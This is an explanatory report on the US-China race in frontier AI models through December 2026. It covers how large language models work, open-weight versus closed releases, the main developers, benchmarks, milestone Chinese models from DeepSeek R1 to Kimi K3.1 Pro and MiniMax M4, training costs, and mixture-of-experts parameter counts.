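# US-China Competition in Frontier AI and the Rise of Chinese Models

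## Which companies, models and measures are being compared?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which the industry calls frontier models. Until 2025, almost all of these came from a handful of American firms, most of them in or near Silicon Valley. Chinese companies now release models that come close behind, and they publish the largest models that anyone may download and run. The American bank JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race" and holds that no single metric can assess it. People who say that one country is ahead, or that the other is catching up, often use different measures.

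### What a large language model is

Almost all the models in the comparison are large language models (LLMs), computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software splits the existing text into tokens, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could follow. The software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. LLMs write chatbot replies, code and mathematical proofs this way. Many current models also take in pictures, video and speech.

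The predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers used in the calculation. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. They start out random, and a program, rather than an engineer, adjusts them during training. The program feeds the model some real text, takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes an error of −log p. The error is zero if p was 1, about 0.7 if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more text. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

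A model at this stage (a "base model") continues a text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and training reinforces the attempts that pass a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the techniques behind the recent rapid gains.

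Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Training is a large upfront expense, whereas inference costs something with every answer, and companies usually bill for it by the token. For example, Google's model costs $3 per million tokens that a customer sends and $15 per million that it returns, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator of AI models.

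More inference can also produce better answers. Current models work through intermediate steps before they reply, and customers can choose how much of that work to pay for. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A published score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, usually the most expensive one. A lab short of chips is also at a disadvantage both when it trains a model and when it serves customers.

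### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model produces a very large file of parameters. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps the files for its leading models on servers it controls. Customers use these closed models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameter files.

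These models are usually open-weight rather than open source, though press coverage often calls them "open source". Luong reserves "open source" for models whose developers release the code and training data along with the weights, and notes that most models people describe as open are only open-weight. An outsider can run and modify an open-weight model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what text it was trained on.

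The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse some of them, change or withdraw the model, and earn money on every token. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it in private, adapt it into a derivative model, or sell a service based on it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state news agency article, reports that Moonshot also released a technical report and key training infrastructure, and calls K3 the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people who use K3 will rent it from a company that has the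 servers.

American models are mostly closed and Chinese ones mostly open-weight, with exceptions on both sides. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, with some restrictions, and Luong writes only that "most" Chinese labs publish theirs. A model can also be called open-weight before its weights are public. In October 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog as its most capable open-weight model, although nobody outside the company could download it yet. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company promised the weights for 4 November. The distinction matters because on 27 October Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 46, while the best models with weights already public scored 32.

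### The developers

The table lists the five American and seven Chinese developers that come up most often in the comparison.

| Developer | Home city | Type of owner | Main model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | For-profit company under a non-profit foundation | GPT |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Public shareholders, since November 2026 | Claude |
| Google DeepMind | London; parent in Mountain View, California | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed technology group | Gemini |
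| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Listed social media company | Muse; earlier Llama |
| xAI | Palo Alto, California | Part of SpaceX, a listed rocket and satellite company | Grok |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Private company with roots in a hedge fund | DeepSeek (V and R series) |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Listed e-commerce and cloud group | Qwen |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Private start-up | Kimi |
| Z.ai | Beijing | Listed company that began at Tsinghua University | GLM |
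| MiniMax | Shanghai | Listed start-up | MiniMax M series |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Private internet company, the creator of TikTok | Doubao (Seed) |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Listed internet and games group | Hunyuan |

The owners differ greatly in how much money they can raise. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. MiniMax raised $619 million on the Hong Kong exchange, according to Luong, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised. Chinese developers also finance one another. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, a newsletter digest of press reports, describes a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion backed by Tencent, which builds competing models.

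Any such table makes the Chinese side look tidier than it is. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune, Gul (2026) argues that a few prominent American companies can build frontier-grade models, compared with dozens in China. Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and the phone maker Xiaomi all have model families. So does Meituan, a food-delivery company, which released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips.

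Gul's contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because it counts American and Chinese companies by different standards. Gul limits the American frontier to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies competing for first place overall, but includes any Chinese company with a model that is competitive or among the strongest of its kind. Few if any Chinese companies would currently meet the American standard, while applying the Chinese standard to both countries would add Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia to the American list. Gul's point about resilience still holds, since several Chinese developers would remain near the front if one or two others stumbled.

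Few labs from outside the US and China appear in the comparison. In early September 2026, the seven highest-ranked labs on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI (now called SpaceXAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. The order has changed since, but five of the seven are American and two, Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but counts as American here because its owner is American. The most likely reason for Europe's absence from the top seven is lower spending. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and neither companies nor governments in Europe have spent nearly as much.

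### Five yardsticks

Claims about who leads rest on one or more of five measures.

- Counting model releases shows how many companies in a country can build a serious model and how often they do it, but a minor update counts for as much as a breakthrough. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, and the fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, scored one point more than its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon.
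- Parameter counts give the size of a model and a rough idea of the hardware needed to run it, but they are a poor guide to quality, and the developers of closed models seldom publish them. For xAI's Grok 4, Luong can offer only an estimate of between 1.7 and 3 trillion.
- Tested capability comes closest to what most people mean by "ahead", though the result depends on which tests an evaluator picks and on whether developers have trained their models on the questions.
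- Developer adoption, which analysts measure by downloads, derivative models and traffic through online marketplaces, shows what programmers choose to build on. Download figures leave out closed models altogether, however, and with them most of the strongest American ones, and many people who download a model never put it to use.
- Numbers of users and revenue show what the public and businesses use and pay for, but they also depend on price, on marketing and on who may sell where: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their assistants in mainland China.

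Many of the arguments depend on capability tests, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, consists of 132 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model passes a task if the project's maintainer would accept its change to the code, and a single serious fault reduces the attempt's score to zero. Cognition, the company that wrote the tasks, keeps them private so that no developer can train on them. Terminal-Bench-Science, also in the index, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer.

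An index then combines such results using weights chosen by its publisher. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter each to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Changing how the index is built can greatly alter the gaps between models. Under the previous version, the best open-weight model (by a count that included K3.1 Pro) was 3 points behind the leader, compared with 12 points under version 5.

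### The position in early December 2026

American companies hold the top places among models that the public can use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came in second on its release in mid-November, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place a day later. When version 5 of the index came out on 27 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models and was 12 points behind the overall leader. That gap is already out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each since released a model that scores higher than the leader did then. Chinese labs have also kept releasing models, and MiniMax presented M4 in Shanghai on 6 December.

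The public rankings also leave out some of the strongest models. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer think these can be released safely. Outsiders can't easily judge how much more powerful these models are, but some of the results are public. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used a research version of Claude, not available to the public, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

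Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, Chinese models could match the best public American ones while the gap between the laboratories stayed the same or grew. Chinese developers also have unreleased work. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 at its launch, blamed a shortage of computing power, and said a stronger version would follow soon, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

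Luong defines frontier models as the most capable ones available at a given time. Companies also apply the term to their own new products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's "new frontier model", although it launched in second place. A stricter definition covers the most capable models in existence, released or not, which plainly includes the internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent evaluators can seldom test internal models, so nearly every figure for the gap between the US and China measures only the gap between their released models.

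## How did Chinese labs come to rival Silicon Valley's?

The gap can be dated only from the models that laboratories have released, not from their internal ones. In 2023 Chinese companies were well behind OpenAI. By January 2025 DeepSeek had matched an American model that was four months old. In July 2026 Moonshot came close to matching the best American products, about six months sooner than some industry leaders had expected.

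### The lag after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no Chinese company had anything comparable. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot two days later with recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell during the event. The US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China only five months earlier.

Chinese developers could still learn from what others published. Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Meta helped popularise open-weight models with Llama in 2023. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for the Yi model it released that November. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which later led the Chinese field, were also founded in 2023.

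DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) treats it as a direct competitor to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. By that comparison, DeepSeek was about seven months behind OpenAI.

### DeepSeek R1 and the fall in share prices

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had previewed a reasoning model, o1, the previous September without explaining in detail how it worked. R1 performed about as well as o1, and DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method.

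DeepSeek relied mainly on reinforcement learning rather than on examples of reasoning that people had selected. For each question, the model wrote a group of attempts and a program gave each one a reward, r. The program calculated each attempt's advantage as (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If one attempt in four is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. This technique, group relative policy optimization, saves the computing power that a second model would need to judge the attempts.

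Other researchers quickly took up the approach. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work on reinforcement learning in LLMs in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value. Gul puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. Many investors had assumed that better models would require ever more chips, and now read that a Chinese company had trained one for less than $6 million. That figure came from the report on V3, published a month earlier. In January DeepSeek added R1 and a free app, which had by then reached the top of Apple's American download chart.

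### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and Washington barred from sale there in 2023. A GPU hour is one of these chips running for one hour.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
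| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its chips or spent as a company. According to the report, the total also excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. The calculation doesn't include salaries either.

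The reported 2.8 million GPU hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design would need about 2.5 million. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower hourly price. DeepSeek was efficient, but the computing it used fits the known relationship between a model's size, its data and the computing it needs.

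The omitted experiments can be expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example of developers reducing training costs to one number. The Olmo team ran four versions of one post-training stage, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, to tune a single setting. That took almost 37,000 GPU hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training.

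In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed an even lower figure of $294,000 for training R1. Scientific American's subheading says that the company made the model "for $300,000", but the article explains that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, the base model for R1. Together, the two cost about $5.9 million, which still excludes research costs.

Cost comparisons with American models are even less precise. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those at about $280 million each. Scientific American puts the cost of rival models in the tens of millions of dollars, which implies a much smaller gap. DeepSeek's final training run was cheap, but the published figure doesn't show that a new company could have built V3 for $5.6 million.

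Post-training's share of compute has also grown much larger since then. It took 0.2% of V3's GPU hours, whereas MiniMax reports using the equivalent of 20% of pre-training compute on reinforcement learning for M4, its December 2026 model.

### More labs reach the front

For a few months DeepSeek seemed to be an exception. Then, in April 2025, Alibaba released its Qwen3 family, with models sized for hardware from laptops to data centres. Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K2, whose design was close to DeepSeek-V3's, an early example of one Chinese lab building on another's published work.

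Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on 6 November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. But it improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1, and it fell short of GPT-5 and even the older Claude Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering tasks. CAISI still saw "growing depth" in China, because more companies were now working at the domestic frontier.

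These companies were also raising money. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5 in February.

DeepSeek took 16 months to follow V3 with V4, which arrived on 24 April 2026 to a muted reaction. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, judged in its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the model did not narrow the American lead. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both appeared that month with large gains. McGuire also found V4 only narrowly ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, so the Chinese labs were now closer to one another than to the Americans. V4's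 main novelty was that DeepSeek had adapted it to run on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company.

In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. US officials then briefly disrupted access to it for some users abroad and for foreign nationals, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a few days later. The company wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). GLM-5.2's test results were close to those of top American closed models, which undermined a common view among Western analysts that China was at least six months behind.

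### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives the date as 16 July, while *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives it as 17 July. Gordon writes that many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested that one would arrive in early 2027.

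Some of the coverage overstated the evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the "commanding lead" gone. Gordon reported that Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, had placed K3 above every other model, but The Straits Times specifies that this ranking was for building web interfaces. Vals AI, another evaluator, ranked K3 second overall, behind Fable 5, and The Straits Times reports that Artificial Analysis found K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

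Moonshot claimed less for K3 than the headlines did. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quotes the company as saying that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Axios makes a better-supported claim, that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier a few weeks earlier, since Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

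Share prices fell again, though less than in 2025, and partly because a sell-off in chip companies was already under way. On 17 July the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite a large rise in profit, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down only 1.2% in afternoon trading. The largest fall Gordon lists was at Z.ai, which lost almost 30% in Hong Kong. Investors evidently saw K3 as a threat to Moonshot's Chinese competitors as well as to American companies.

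Moonshot soon ran short of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The company said requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were nearing the limit of its clusters, The Standard's *Chinas Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand IPO push* reports. It reserved capacity for existing paying users and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches.

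The pause reflected both strong demand and limited supply. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but that the main cause was more likely its failure to foresee K3's popularity. In April, DeepSeek had similarly been unable to offer the larger version of V4 to most customers.

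Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on the day of Moonshot's pause and claimed the model was second only to Fable 5. Within about five weeks, three Chinese companies had presented models that they or outside testers placed near the leading American ones.

### From Kimi K3.1 Pro to MiniMax M4

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, or 24 October in China (李, 2026, *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Kimi blog describes it as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. On the day of its release, Artificial Analysis ranked it above GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that no open-weight model, or model about to become open-weight, had scored so well against the frontier. Four days later, a new version of the Artificial Analysis index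 put it much further behind the leader. Moonshot released the weights in November, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, initially through its subscription service for programmers. An ordinary LLM passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. GLM-5.4 runs one group of layers several times, so it does more calculation with the same parameters. Z.ai says this makes the model as intelligent as ones with two to three trillion parameters, according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) found no published parameter count or benchmark results when the model appeared, so the claim had little support at first.

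MiniMax announced M4 on the evening of 3 December, three days before presenting it in Shanghai. The company places M4 at the front of Chinese and open-weight models, but not of all models. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) reports that MiniMax's shares rose more than 19% that day, but the exchange had closed before the announcement, so the rise reflected expectations at most. Reuters had reported in July that MiniMax might release a model of this size as early as the third quarter, and M4 came at least two months later than that. Its weights are due some weeks after the launch, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

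### Who releases more often?

The table sets the main Chinese releases beside prominent American models of the same period.

| Date | Chinese release | American models of the time | What the Chinese release changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ernie Bot | GPT-4 | Exposed the size of the lag |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Competed with a leading American chat model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | Made a strong reasoning model and its method public |
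| April 2025 | Qwen3 | o3 | Offered open-weight models in many sizes |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Grok 4 | Brought Moonshot to the front of the Chinese field |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Took first place among Chinese models in CAISI's tests |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Renewed Z.ai's challenge after its listing |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Ran on Huawei chips |
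| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, LongCat 2.0 | Claude Fable 5 | Cast doubt on a six-month lag |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max preview | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Came close to the best American products |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Briefly ranked second on a leading index |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Introduced looped layers in Z.ai's flagship |
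| December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | The November models | Added another Chinese model of nearly three trillion parameters |

The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies are speeding up their releases, but individually they aren't faster than American companies. Moonshot released seven numbered Kimi models from July 2025 to October 2026, or one about every eleven weeks. OpenAI released at least five numbered GPT versions in the seven months from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released its four autumn models in seven weeks. China's launches are steady because many companies release models at different times.

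Many of these launches are also updates to existing models. Moonshot took a year to get from K2 to K3, but only 14 weeks to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro by further training. Counting version numbers therefore overstates how often a company in either country trains a new base model.

### State support and talent

The Chinese government's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030, and President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference where Moonshot exhibited K3 that China should "encourage open source". China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, joined the funding round of more than $2 billion that Moonshot completed in May 2026, according to The Standard. McGuire says that DeepSeek reportedly adapted V4 to Huawei's chips at Beijing's direction, and thinks subsidies probably help keep DeepSeek's prices low.

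This is evidence that officials supported the labs, but it doesn't show that they planned the breakthroughs. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project, and Xi's endorsement of open models came 18 months after R1. The state's influence is clearer in the choice of chips than in the timing or design of any model.

There is less evidence about the researchers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, but one founder's education is weak evidence about the thousands of people who work in these labs. Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon quotes, says the labs are short of talent as well as chips and capital. Investors value experienced people. In November 2026 the former head of Alibaba's Qwen team raised money for a new company, Pragmatik Labs, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to a TechNode headline.

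### Do many labs matter more than one strong one?

Gul sees a large number of labs as a source of resilience, and also thinks different Chinese companies can lead in different areas even if none ever beats the Americans at everything. ByteDance, for example, has led in video generation with Seedance. One way to test the resilience argument on general-purpose models is to remove the best Chinese model at a given date and see how much China would have lost.

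China would have lost almost nothing without DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, because Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 performed about as well. The loss would also have been small without K3 in July, because China would still have had GLM-5.2 from the month before and the preview of Qwen3.8-Max, if Alibaba described it fairly.

On the new Artificial Analysis index in October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was further ahead of every model with public weights, including K3, than it was behind the overall leader. This comparison excludes some Chinese models because they are closed, and GLM-5.4 and M4 may since have narrowed Moonshot's lead. Still, there can be periods when only one Chinese lab is near the very top.

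The labs are also less independent of one another than they appear. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan build their own models, and all three have invested in Moonshot. Nearly every lab faces the same limits on chips, so a tighter supply would slow most of them together. Having many labs therefore protects China much better against one company's bad decisions or bankruptcy than against a chip shortage.

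Open publication makes Chinese AI labs stronger as a group because they can build on each other's work. DeepSeek popularised a design for cheaper large models, and Moonshot used a similar design for K2 and later overtook DeepSeek. If Moonshot faltered, its rivals could start from K3.1 Pro's published weights.

Individual labs have nevertheless produced the largest jumps. R1 and K3 changed expectations about China, while dozens of other releases did not. Having many labs mainly shortens the wait for the next strong model, but China's distance from the American frontier has so far depended on whichever one or two labs are ahead.

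## What do parameter counts say about who is ahead?

Parameter counts are a weak guide to who is ahead, because some small models score as well as much larger ones. They appear in most accounts of the race because Chinese developers usually publish them. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, People's Daily called it the largest open-source model in the world and counted growth in parameters among the year's breakthroughs by Chinese companies.

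### Total and active parameters

Most of the largest models with published designs are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters on each token. They therefore have two parameter counts, the total and the number active per token.

Each layer of an LLM has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

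The router is a small calculation that combines x, the long list of numbers representing a token inside the model, with learned weights for each expert to get that expert's score. Only the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, where E₁(x), E₂(x) and so on are the chosen experts' outputs and g₁, g₂ and so on are their scores, rescaled to add up to 1. The next layer repeats the process with its own experts. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, so developers don't assign subjects such as law or chemistry to particular experts. They do have to prevent the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, which would leave the others almost untrained.

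*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the effect with Mixtral 8x7B, an early model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and its router picks two of eight experts. These figures imply that each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters, counted across all layers, and that every token also uses about 1.7 billion shared parameters. Processing a token takes about as much calculation as in a dense model of 13 billion parameters, but the computer must hold all 47 billion in memory because the next token may need any of the experts.

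Moonshot took this design much further. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. In nearly every layer, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token.

Before the weights came out, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the real number. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives exactly 50 billion, but this calculation leaves out the attention layers and the two shared experts. Applying the Mixtral equations to K3 gives about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. So an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of two even when the total and the number of experts are public.

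### The published sizes of Chinese models

The table gives sizes for prominent Chinese models. A dash means that the source for that model gives only a total.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
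| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 753 billion | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (same design as K3) | 3.7% |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | 750 billion | – | – |

The numbers for K2 come from the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), which cautions that developers count active parameters in different ways. The total parameter count for Qwen3.8 comes from Xinhua, the total for V4 Pro from 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), and the total for GLM-5.3 from ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

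The size of the largest model in the table grew about fourfold in 19 months, from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3. The later models are no larger than K3, and several are much smaller. K3.1 Pro, the record-holder according to People's Daily, is K3 with more post-training, so the two are the same size. Kimi calls K3.1 Pro a "3T-class" model and Franzen calls it a 3-trillion-parameter one, but its page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, lists 2.8 trillion.

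### American sizes are mostly guesses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their flagship closed models. OpenAI did publish the size of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that is far from its best. It has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active.

The figures in circulation for the flagships are estimates or rumours. A newsletter writer, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, collects several of them:

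- GPT-4, from 2023, supposedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. People often repeat this number as fact, but OpenAI has never confirmed it.
- Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 may have about 1.5 trillion each. This rests on a remark by Michael Truell, the head of the coding-tool company Cursor, that Opus and GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. The choice of versions is scaling01's guess.
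- Estimates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are closer to 3 trillion.
- Rumour puts Anthropic's Mythos at 10 trillion, and scaling01 writes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Meta are working on models of that size.

If these numbers are roughly right, K3 was about as large as the GPT model it competed with in July, and less than a third the size of Mythos. It was also the first open-weight model larger than GPT-4, which had come out more than three years earlier. But a size comparison can't replace a capability test, because the two give very different lags. Open-weight models would be over three years behind by size, yet DeepSeek-V3 comfortably outscored GPT-4 with little more than a third of its rumoured parameters.

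### From parameters to training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, is a better measure of the effort behind it, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. The rule counts only active parameters because the experts that the router doesn't select aren't used for that token.

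DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and close to Epoch's guess for GPT-5.

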